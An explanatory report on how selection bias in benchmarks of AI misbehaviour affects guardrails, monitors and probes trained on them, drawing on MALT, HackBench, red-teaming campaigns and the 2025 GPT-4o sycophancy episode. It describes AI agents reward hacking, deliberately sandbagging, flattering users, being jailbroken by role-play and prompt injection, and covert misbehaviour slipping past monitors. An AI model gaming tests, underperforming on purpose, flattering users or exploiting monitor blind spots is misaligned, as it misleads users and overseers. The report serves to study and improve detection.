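# Selection bias in benchmarks of AI misbehaviour and its effect on classifiers trained on them

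## What misbehaviour benchmarks are and how classifiers are trained on them

A misbehaviour benchmark is a collection of labelled examples of AI systems doing things their developers or users would object to, such as helping with a harmful request, deceiving someone or cheating on a task. Some benchmarks instead collect requests meant to elicit this behaviour. Developers use benchmarks to train and test classifiers, which here means any systems that label a prompt, a response or a whole transcript as harmful or benign. A random sample of ordinary use would contain very little misbehaviour, so benchmark makers have to search for it, and what they find depends on where and how they search. If the examples they collect differ systematically from the cases the classifier will be used on, the benchmark has selection bias.

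The problem is hard to detect when a classifier is tested on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier of malicious prompts on a pool of datasets that included mosscap, a set of attempts to trick a language model into revealing a password. The classifier was right on 99.5% of the mosscap prompts held back from training. When Fomin retrained it without mosscap, its accuracy on mosscap fell to 79.4%. Every prompt in mosscap is an attack, so the classifier went from missing about one attack in 200 to missing about one in five. The two figures come from different samples of mosscap, so the size of the drop is approximate.

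### From behaviour to classifier

The steps are much the same for every benchmark. Someone notices some of a model's behaviour or deliberately provokes it. The builders keep some of these cases and drop others. People or other models label the remaining cases, and the builders add benign examples for contrast. They then train a classifier, or take a ready-made one, and score it on examples not used to train it.

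METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. It wanted examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. To find reward hacking, it searched old runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack", used some automated classification, and had people review every hit. This gave 103 unprompted examples. A hack that earned an ordinary score and had none of these words in its transcript was much less likely to be included.

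METR's search found no examples of sandbagging, so METR wrote instructions telling a model to underperform. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because that model followed such instructions far more consistently than the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR tried. Claude's written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have revealed the label to any classifier. METR therefore had a second model edit the reasoning, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". It ran the unprompted transcripts through the same editing model so that classifiers could not identify the prompted ones by signs of editing. The benign set contained 1,014 runs that people had checked and 8,229 that METR presumed benign because no misbehaviour had been found in them.

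Which examples a benchmark keeps can matter as much as how they are found. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a test set of 3,010 examples. They accepted a response as "specification gaming" (exploiting a loophole in how a task is set or scored) only if two experts agreed and it could be matched with a clearly benign answer to the same request. They sensibly required the match because, without one, it is often impossible to tell gaming from incompetence. But a classifier in use will also meet the ambiguous cases that this rule excludes.

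### How the examples arrive

The collection process is everything that determines which examples enter a dataset, including who elicited or reported them, which model they came from, and what instructions and filters were used. In this report, a dataset produced by one collection process is one source.

In a red-teaming campaign, people attack a model to find out what they can make it do. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to behave badly while avoiding obvious profanity and keeping to one topic per attack. This produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people. Public competitions draw more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 271,588 chats by 464 participants, of which 8,648 yielded a successful attack. Such material is usually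 narrowed down further before it becomes a benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used a stricter model judge to check submissions from an earlier competition, then sampled at most five attacks for each combination of target behaviour and model, 4,700 in all.

User reports come from people who were upset or alert enough to make them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) uses 185 reports from a survey that also accepted second-hand accounts from parents, siblings and partners. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) codes 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, and warns that frequency in such a corpus is not frequency among all children's interactions with AI.

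Developers can also draw on their own traffic. To train a moderation classifier at OpenAI, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled production traffic in three ways: at random, from texts that the existing classifier scored as likely violations, and from texts on which it was most uncertain. The last two methods found up to 22 times as many undesired examples of rare kinds as random sampling did. However, they depend on the existing classifier's scores, so a kind of harm to which it gives confidently low scores can enter only through the random sample. Flagged traffic also does not always come from ordinary use. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that when OpenAI ran a monitoring system over its internal coding agents, many of the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from red-teaming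 by its own staff.

When researchers have too few natural examples of misbehaviour, they make more, either by instructing a model to misbehave, as METR did, or by writing the misconduct into a transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a benchmark of reward hacking by AI research agents. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the few hacks they committed were of few types. The builders therefore wrote a taxonomy of hacks, injected examples into 128 transcripts, and added 41 transcripts with natural hacks. As a result, three quarters of the transcripts contain hacks based on a list that people wrote in advance.

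A benchmark can also elicit misbehaviour without instructing the model to misbehave, by placing it in an environment where misbehaving helps it complete the task. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a safe tool that keeps returning errors and an unsafe tool that would do the same job, then sends messages that increase the pressure. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks with garbled tests that a model can pass only by cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses 103 transcripts from these tasks and their intact originals; 42 of the transcripts contain a successful hack. Such misbehaviour is spontaneous in the sense that the model was not told to misbehave, but ordinary work rarely resembles ImpossibleBench.

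The remaining method is to have another model search for misbehaviour. Anthropic released a tool that does this, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers write seed instructions, an "auditor" model turns each into an interaction with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic says the scores let researchers quickly filter for the interesting transcripts. A model can also search existing transcripts. The HackBench team found its candidates for natural hacks by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen transcripts, each split into eight chunks, and people then audited the results. Any hack that the screening model missed would not have reached the auditors this way.

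Builders also select the benign examples. In Fomin's pool, six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, among them the Enron corpus of company emails. A classifier can do well on such a pool by labelling text as benign when it is formatted like an email. A feature like this, which predicts the label only because of how someone assembled the data, is called a shortcut. Pairing malicious examples with similar benign ones helps. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) do this in *RH-Detect*, a benchmark that pools eleven reward-hacking datasets. They keep the clean partner of a hack where the source provides one, and otherwise try to take a clean response from the same task or the same part of the source. When the task is the same, a classifier can no longer use its subject matter to predict the label, although it might still use length and style.

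### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers check whether a user is asking for something harmful. Others check the model's own conduct, and have to find misconduct in a reply or a long record of commands, often when the request itself was innocent. In the median HackBench transcript, only 0.6% of the commands are part of a hack.

Three types of classifier are common. Guardrails screen a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Monitors are language models that read another model's output or transcript and judge whether that model misbehaved. Probes are small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) rather than the text itself. Fomin's classifier is a probe.

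A guardrail built for one task may do poorly at another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, on two sets of violations. It flagged 85% in a curated set and 54% in AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. The paper's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly cover violations by agents. One would expect this mismatch between the classifier's purpose and its use even if Meta's training examples had been a flawless sample of harmful content.

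### How to score one

Suppose a classifier marks 200 examples, half of them misbehaviour.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that the classifier fails to flag, here 10/100 or 0.10. The false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 5/100 or 0.05. Neither rate depends on the mix of the two classes, so an operator can't work out from them alone what share of flags are correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misbehaviour. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. Among a million such prompts, the classifier in the table would catch 360 of the 400 real cases and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

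Most classifiers give each example a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that traces this trade-off, summarises it without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful examples score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful example scores higher in three of the four harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

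A high AUROC can overstate how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. On the reviewed part of MALT, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, but at a 5% false alarm rate the best still missed 10 to 20% of the misbehaviour. Quan and colleagues point out that when examples from several sources are pooled into one AUROC, a detector can also gain credit for ranking easy hacks from one source above easy benign cases from another. They report an average over sources alongside the pooled figure.

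### Biased samples, wrong labels and adaptive opponents

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women to the training data and the detector improves, because the problem was in her sample. Her colleague has a system trained on human ratings to predict which job candidates are suitable, and it also does badly for women. He adds more women to his data but nothing changes, because his labels, the human ratings, were a poor proxy for actual qualification.

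Misbehaviour benchmarks can have both wrong labels and missing cases. METR expects about 6% of its presumed benign runs to be mislabelled. That is roughly 490 transcripts, more than the total in which it confirmed unprompted misbehaviour. A model judge labelled the reward-hacking transcripts from garbled coding tasks, and it agreed with human annotation at an F1 of 0.784, a measure that combines the share of real hacks found with the share of flags that are correct. Relabelling can fix such errors, but it can't add cases that never entered the dataset.

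Attackers who adapt are a separate problem. Someone who learns what a classifier blocks will write something else, and no fixed sample protects against that, even if it was representative when collected. Fomin states explicitly that testing on a held-out dataset measures robustness to ordinary change in the data, not to such an attacker. Red-teaming data does include text from people who adapted, but they adapted to the system they were attacking at the time.

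Suresh and Guttag also describe evaluation bias, which arises when the test data misrepresent the population on which people will use the system. This bias made the 99.5% result on mosscap misleading, because the same collection process had supplied both the training and test prompts.

Anyone relying on a classifier would want to know whether the collection process biases it, so that it responds partly to how the examples were collected, and whether it still works on misbehaviour collected in other ways. The usual check on this second point, called transfer, is a source-held-out test like Fomin's, which trains the classifier on some sources and scores it on another. A poor result does not settle whether the classifier is biased, because a new source tends to differ in several ways at once. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small monitor on insecure code, its miss rate on that category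 fell from 0.59 to zero, while its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 0.86, but both the type of misbehaviour and the method of producing examples had changed. Similarly, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that even the guardrail whose score fell least did 6.5 percentage points worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts were also more subtly phrased. A good result can also mislead when the sources share a collection method. Fomin warns that the test then understates the drop to expect in deployment, because a shortcut common to all the sources still works on the held-out one.

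## Statistical theory of what selection does to a classifier

Economists did much of the early work on selection bias, because survey respondents are rarely a random sample of the people who could have responded. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the bias as the result of omitting a variable related to each person's chance of entering the sample. He applied the method to women's labour supply, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, credits Heckman with the insight that analysts who can estimate this chance can use it to correct the model. Heckman's procedure works only for linear regression, so she restated the problem for classifiers.

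### The odds formula

Let x stand for everything the classifier can read about a case, such as the words of a prompt or the commands in a transcript. Let Y = 1 if the case is misbehaviour and Y = 0 if it is benign. Let S = 1 if the case entered the dataset. A developer wants to know P(Y=1 | x), the probability of misbehaviour given x in the population where the classifier will run. The dataset holds only cases with S = 1, so training on it can estimate only P(Y=1 | x, S=1). Bayes' rule connects the two:

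P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, Y=1) × P(Y=1 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

P(Y=0 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, Y=0) × P(Y=0 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes the shared denominator and turns the probabilities into odds (a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1):

odds(Y=1 | x, S=1) = odds(Y=1 | x) × r(x)

where r(x) = P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0).

r(x) is how many times more likely a case of misbehaviour was to enter the dataset than a benign case that looks the same to the classifier. Suppose the builders keep every reward hack with certain features and one in fifty of the benign runs that share them. Then r is 50, and a transcript whose true odds of being a hack are 1 to 50 has even odds in the dataset.

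The formula describes what an ideal learner with unlimited data would learn from the dataset. Real classifiers make additional errors. The effect of selection on the ideal learner depends on whether r equals 1, is some other constant, or varies with x.

### When r equals 1

If r is 1 for every x, selection depended only on x, so misbehaviour was as likely to enter the dataset as a benign case with the same x. The odds of misbehaviour in the dataset are then correct for each x, and only the mix of inputs differs from the population. Statisticians call this covariate shift. OpenAI's sampling of its own traffic for a moderation classifier comes close to it, because the existing classifier's scores depended only on the text, and people labelled the texts after they were selected by score.

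Training on the wrong mix of examples can still hurt a classifier. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a public collection of records about individuals, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. She scored the classifiers on people of all ages. For logistic regression, the disadvantage of training on the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent of the others given the label, got worse as the biased sample grew. Support vector machines improved with more data but still did worse than when trained on an unbiased sample.

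Logistic regression is safe here only if its formula can express the true relation between x and Y. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, with enough data, ordinary fitting is optimal for a model that meets this condition, but a misspecified model, which does not, needs its examples weighted to match the population. A small probe is unlikely to capture the exact relation between a language model's activations and misbehaviour, so the mix of training examples will probably affect where it makes errors.

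Testing is a different matter, because a test score is an average over inputs and changes with the mix even when the classifier has learned everything correctly. Zadrozny concludes that correcting for selection matters more in evaluation than in training. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of overt misbehaviour, where the transcript plainly shows what the model is doing, and 30% of covert misbehaviour, where the model hides it. If 90% of the misbehaviour in a benchmark is overt, the benchmark will report a detection rate of

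0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

In a population where only 20% of the misbehaviour is overt, the same monitor detects

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%.

The miss rate rises from 11.5% to 57%, although the monitor has not changed and no individual case has become harder to detect. The same calculation applies whether or not r equals 1, as long as the benchmark contains too much of one kind of misbehaviour. Overt misbehaviour is easier to find, so most searches will probably return too much of it.

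Suresh and Guttag describe a real example of the same arithmetic. Commercial face-analysis systems performed much worse on darker-skinned women, who appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks. A system that failed on all of those images would have lost at most 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on the first benchmark and 4.4 on the second.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look falsely good when a study includes too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. They thought better-designed studies might have prevented the early optimism about the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which later disappointed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a hypothetical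 test for bacterial infection. In one study, of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test catches 97% of the infections and clears 97% of the controls. In a second study, in the general population, it catches 72% and clears 92%. If a tenth of a family doctor's patients with such symptoms are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, notes that studies which sample the ill and the healthy separately often include people whose status is more clear-cut than it is in practice. A dataset pooled from one all-harmful source and one all-benign source has the same design. The effect isn't universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which only about one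 in three showed a significant link between how common a disease was and how well the test performed.

### When r is constant but not 1

Misbehaviour is rare, so builders usually keep a far larger share of it than of benign cases. If they select only by label, r is the same large number for every x. Multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change their order, so the classifier still ranks cases correctly. Each class in the dataset is also representative of that class in the population, so AUROC carries over to the population, as do the miss rate and false alarm rate at any given threshold.

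Selection also makes the usual threshold of 0.5 wrong for the population. Suppose one case in 10,000 is misbehaviour, and the builders keep all of it and one in 9,999 of the benign cases, to get two classes of equal size. Then r, the ratio of the two sampling rates, is 9,999. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in the dataset, but odds of 99 to 9,999 in the population, a probability of just under 1%. Hein, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, shows that an operator who wants to flag whatever is more likely than not to be misbehaviour should move the threshold from 0.5 to r/(1 + r), here 0.9999. An operator would usually choose a lower threshold, accepting many false alarms to catch one serious case, but would still need r to convert a score into a probability.

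The base rate affects precision, the share of flags that are correct, just as much. For example, suppose a classifier with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate is run on a million cases.

| | Base rate of one half | Base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 500,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 450,000 | 90 |
| Benign | 500,000 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 19,998 |
| Precision | 97.8% | 0.45% |

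At the lower base rate, reviewers must check about 223 flags for each real case. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, and few benchmarks contain enough benign examples to confirm a rate that low. A monitor that raised no false alarms on MALT's 1,014 checked benign runs could still have an actual false alarm rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

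Correcting the threshold takes an estimate of the base rate, and the training data may not supply one. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, study training sets made up of confirmed positives and unlabelled cases, some of which are positive too. Most of MALT's benign runs are like this, since METR only presumed them benign. A classifier trained to separate the two groups estimates the probability that a case has a label, which is lower than the probability that it is positive. If every positive had the same chance c of getting a label, then

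P(labelled | x) = c × P(Y=1 | x).

If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples gives scores that equal the true probabilities multiplied by c, the fraction of positives that are labelled. The scores are too low, but the ranking is still right. The average score on labelled positives held back from training gives an estimate of c. In a simulation where one positive in five had a label, Elkan and Noto estimated c as 0.193, against a true value of 0.2. Dividing the scores by c recovers the true probabilities, which can then be used to estimate the base rate.

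The base rate can be estimated from labelled positives and unlabelled cases only when both come from a single sample of the population. If they were collected separately, as in most pooled datasets of misbehaviour, it can't be estimated from them however many examples there are. Users of those datasets would need to label a random sample of real traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have to label about a million cases to find a hundred of misbehaviour.

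The assumption that every positive is equally likely to be labelled is also doubtful. METR's search, for example, was more likely to find conspicuous hacks. A classifier trained to treat all unlabelled runs as benign would then learn to give less conspicuous hacks low scores. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for handling this bias either need an estimate of each positive's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labelling works.

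### When r varies with x

If r is larger for some inputs than for others, selection can change the ranking. Take two prompts, one in the hostile style of a red-teaming chat and one in the style of an office email:

| | True odds of harm | r(x) | Odds in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile chat | 1 to 99 | 1,000 | 10.1 to 1 |
| Office email | 1 to 9 | 10 | 1.1 to 1 |

The email is about ten times as likely as the chat to be harmful, but a classifier that had learned the dataset perfectly would rank the chat higher. An operator can't fix this by moving the threshold, because any threshold low enough to flag the email also flags the chat.

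Shortcuts arise in this way. The extreme case is a pool of two sources, one containing only red-teaming attacks and the other only ordinary emails. No benign text in the style of the attacks entered the pool, so r is infinite for that style, and no harmful text in the style of an email entered, so r is zero for that one. Style therefore predicts the label perfectly in the dataset, whatever the true odds are. A classifier that used only the formatting would get every example right, including held-out test examples, and then fail on a harmful email. Fomin's pool has much the same structure, but each class has several sources, which makes it harder to separate the classes by one formatting habit.

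The examples in such a pool are not enough to identify the intended rule. Another chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* compares the difficulty of carrying a pattern over to new data with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far is green. Every one is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The same observations therefore support contradictory predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. People choose "green" because of what they already know about minerals and colour. In the two-source pool, "flag harmful requests" and "flag anything that isn't an email" fit the examples equally well, and a training algorithm may learn whichever is easier to fit.

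Zadrozny holds that when selection depends on both x and the label, one cannot hope to learn the right mapping from the sample without a record of the features that controlled selection. She advises giving the classifier every variable that affected which cases entered the sample. This would backfire in a pool of single-label sources, because that variable is the source's name, which predicts the label perfectly. Builders of these pools do better to find benign cases that resemble the harmful ones, which brings r closer to a constant across the features that the two kinds of case share.

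Hein's analysis is more encouraging, because a classifier that only outputs yes or no can tolerate a distorted probability. Selection makes its decision wrong only where multiplying the odds of misbehaviour by r moves them across the threshold. If the true odds are 1,000 to 1 and r is 1/10, the odds in the dataset are 100 to 1 and the decision is the same. Hein measures the bias at each x by (r − 1)/(r + 1), which is 0 when selection does not depend on the label and approaches 1 or −1 as selection becomes extreme. If this index always stays between −δ and δ, the extra error is at most δ times the share of the population whose probability, as learned from the dataset, is within δ/2 of one half. If r is between 2/3 and 1.5, δ is 0.2. If 5% of cases have learned probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, selection adds at most one percentage point of error.

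The bound is uninformative for a dataset balanced from very rare misbehaviour, where r is in the thousands and δ is almost 1. But the reasoning behind it still implies that a classifier can label clear-cut cases correctly despite considerable selection bias, and that borderline cases are most at risk. AutoMonitor-Bench leaves out ambiguous cases, so it has few examples of the kind that selection bias affects most.

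### Importance weighting

The standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that the dataset contains too few of. If selection depends only on x, then for any measure of error

average error in the population = average over the dataset of w(x) × error

where w(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x).

The weight also equals the frequency of x in the population divided by its frequency in the dataset, which is the form Shimodaira uses. For the monitor that detects 95% of overt and 30% of covert misbehaviour, overt cases get a weight of 20/90, or 0.22, and covert cases get 80/10, or 8. The weighted detection rate is then 0.9 × 0.22 × 95% + 0.1 × 8 × 30% = 43%, which is the correct rate for the population.

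Zadrozny tried the method on records of donations to a charity. She sampled people with higher incomes with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.3, and drew 1,000 such samples. The unweighted averages consistently overestimated the mean donation of 15.62, while the weighted averages centred on it with slightly more scatter. Zadrozny had set the selection probabilities herself, but someone who doesn't know them can estimate them by training a second classifier to predict from x whether a case entered the dataset. This requires examples from the population, but they don't need labels.

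The weights are the hard part to estimate. The naive approach, according to Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, is to estimate how common each input is in each of the two distributions and then divide. Texts thousands of words long are nearly all unique, so counting them gives little information about how common each one is. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, found that reweighting leads to significant estimation errors when data is limited and selection bias is strong. The monitor example shows why. If the benchmark has 100 cases of misbehaviour, the ten covert ones carry 80% of the weighted estimate, so one more miss among them lowers the estimated detection rate by 8 points.

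Neither reweighting nor more data of the same kind can correct for a kind of misbehaviour that never enters the dataset. Importance weighting requires the overlap condition: P(S=1 | x), the probability that a case x is selected into the dataset, must be above zero for every x that occurs in the population. Suppose a benchmark has no covert cases and a monitor detects 95% of the misbehaviour in it. Weighting the benchmark to match the population's mix of kinds leaves the estimate at 95%, because there are no covert examples to weight up. If 80% of the population's misbehaviour is covert, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 19%, if the monitor misses all of it, to 99%, if it catches all of it. Adding overt examples would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires either covert examples or an assumption about how well detection carries over to them.

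Overlap can also fail for the benign class, and then nobody can estimate the false alarm rate. If a dataset's benign examples are all short and polite, for instance, it provides no evidence of how often the classifier will flag a novelist's violent scene.

### Why red-team data are not a sample of traffic

The argument so far has assumed a population of cases, some of which entered the dataset. That assumption fits user reports and a company's search through its own logs, but not red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote their attacks because the researchers had asked for them, and most of those conversations would otherwise never have taken place. Nobody selected them from ordinary traffic, so there was no decision for S to record. The same is true of instructed misbehaviour, such as the sandbagging in MALT.

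Hein gives the condition under which such data could be treated as if they were a subsample of the population. The ratio of each kind of case's frequency in the dataset to its frequency in the population must have a finite upper bound, and the share of the population that was selected can be at most one divided by that bound. For example, if an attack template makes up 1% of a red-team dataset and one in 100 million ordinary prompts, the ratio is a million. A dataset of 38,961 attacks, the size of Ganguli and colleagues', would then have to be selected from at least about 39 billion prompts. If the template never occurs in ordinary traffic, no selection process could have produced the dataset from that traffic.

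The odds in a red-team dataset still differ from the odds in traffic by some factor at each x, with the same consequences for ranking and thresholds. But this factor no longer reflects anyone's choice of which examples to keep, so even a full account of the collection process wouldn't be enough to calculate it. The theory also assumes that examples are independent draws. A few dozen prolific crowdworkers wrote most of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, so it contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

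### Bounds on transfer

A different branch of theory does without the idea of selection and simply compares two distributions, each with its own rule for labelling. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any classifier of a given type,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

plus a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. The source is where the classifier was trained and the target is where someone will use it.

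The quantity d measures how different the inputs are, on a scale from 0 to 2. It is twice the largest gap, between source and target, in how often any two classifiers of the given type disagree. A related measure can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence. If it misclassified only 10% of red-team prompts and 10% of ordinary traffic, the measure would be 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and for the usual types of classifier d is at least as large. Half of d would then be at least 0.8, so even with a source error of 1%, the bound could at best guarantee a target error of no more than about 81% plus λ.

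The other quantity, λ, is the lowest total error on source and target that a single classifier of the given type can achieve. It is large when source and target label the same things differently. For instance, annotators of a red-team dataset might mark every question about poisons as harmful, while the operator's policy permits most of them. No classifier of that type can then do well on both, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the target. Measuring λ takes labelled examples from the target, which the developer usually lacks. The paper shows how to combine even a few such examples with the source data in training, and the more weight they get, the less d and λ matter.

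A classifier may transfer well even when the bound is high. For example, two sources may be easy to tell apart because every prompt in one begins with a greeting, but a classifier that ignores greetings could do equally well on both. A low bound is also not very informative when misbehaviour is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of 0.01%, so a guarantee of at most 1% error would allow it to miss every case.

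This theory does not give the size of the effect in practice. Hein points out that the training distribution alone contains no information about the selection probabilities, because the cases that would reveal them were left out. The share of misbehaviour that is covert is unknown for the same reason. Even if someone knew r for every input, it would describe only the ideal learner. Whether a particular probe or guardrail relies on the formatting of its sources or on the harm in the text also depends on its architecture, what it learned before it saw the dataset, and how its developers trained it. Testing which it relies on requires labelled cases from outside the collection process.

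## Audits of how the examples were collected

Before training a classifier, researchers can check who wrote the dataset's examples, which models produced them, what instructions the writers had and which kinds of misbehaviour never appear. Such an audit can suggest where r, the factor by which selection distorts the odds of misbehaviour, varies widely, but it doesn't measure r.

### Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming campaign

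Ganguli and colleagues documented their campaign in enough detail for others to audit it. They recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. None was under 25, and only two were 65 or over. Because the data were anonymous, the team couldn't check whether workers from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

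The workers' instructions were to make the assistant behave badly and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions included a few example topics and encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Reviewers later tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. These frequencies reflect what the workers were asked and willing to do more than where the models were weak. For example, attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language.

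Pay also affected the content. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, regardless of how much thought they put in. Some of them reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", which gives a new attack for every choice of X and Y. Since about 50 people wrote 80% of the dataset, one person's template can make up a noticeable part of it. If a developer splits the data at random, versions of the same template will appear in both the training set and the test set, and a classifier can score well by recognising the template.

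Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Only 7,871 targeted models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to avoid harmful replies. Anthropic created this imbalance deliberately to get more data for training a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is and so counts as a classifier in this report. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and the preference model learned from these choices.

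Anthropic then used the preference model to score replies from all the models under attack. The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger according to these scores, but the workers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic had trained these models to get high scores from the preference model, whose red-team examples all came from a different model. The workers' ratings were also unreliable. When three reviewers rated the same attacks, their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the five-point ratings were reduced to success or failure.

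Workers reported that only about 35% of their attacks succeeded. If they were right, a developer who labelled every conversation in the dataset as misbehaviour by the model would mislabel most of them. Labelling every conversation as an attempted attack would be more reasonable, but a classifier trained on those labels would learn to classify users' requests rather than the model's conduct.

Ganguli and colleagues also describe gaps in their dataset. They saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. The team could have suggested such attacks but kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity. Anthropic staff who informally attacked the models also found methods that don't appear in the released dataset. In one, they asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it gave offensive replies. The staff and the crowdworkers attacked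 the same family of models, so these methods were missing because of who attacked and how, not because the models lacked the weaknesses.

### What users report

Users report misconduct only if they notice it and object to it, so they probably file few reports of conduct that pleases them. A 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, provides a partial test of this.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong (quoted in Willison, 2025). But it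 believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes A/B tests before the launch, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one. Users also rated the new version well. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of the favourable user ratings.

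Users then complained that the model had become obsequious, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

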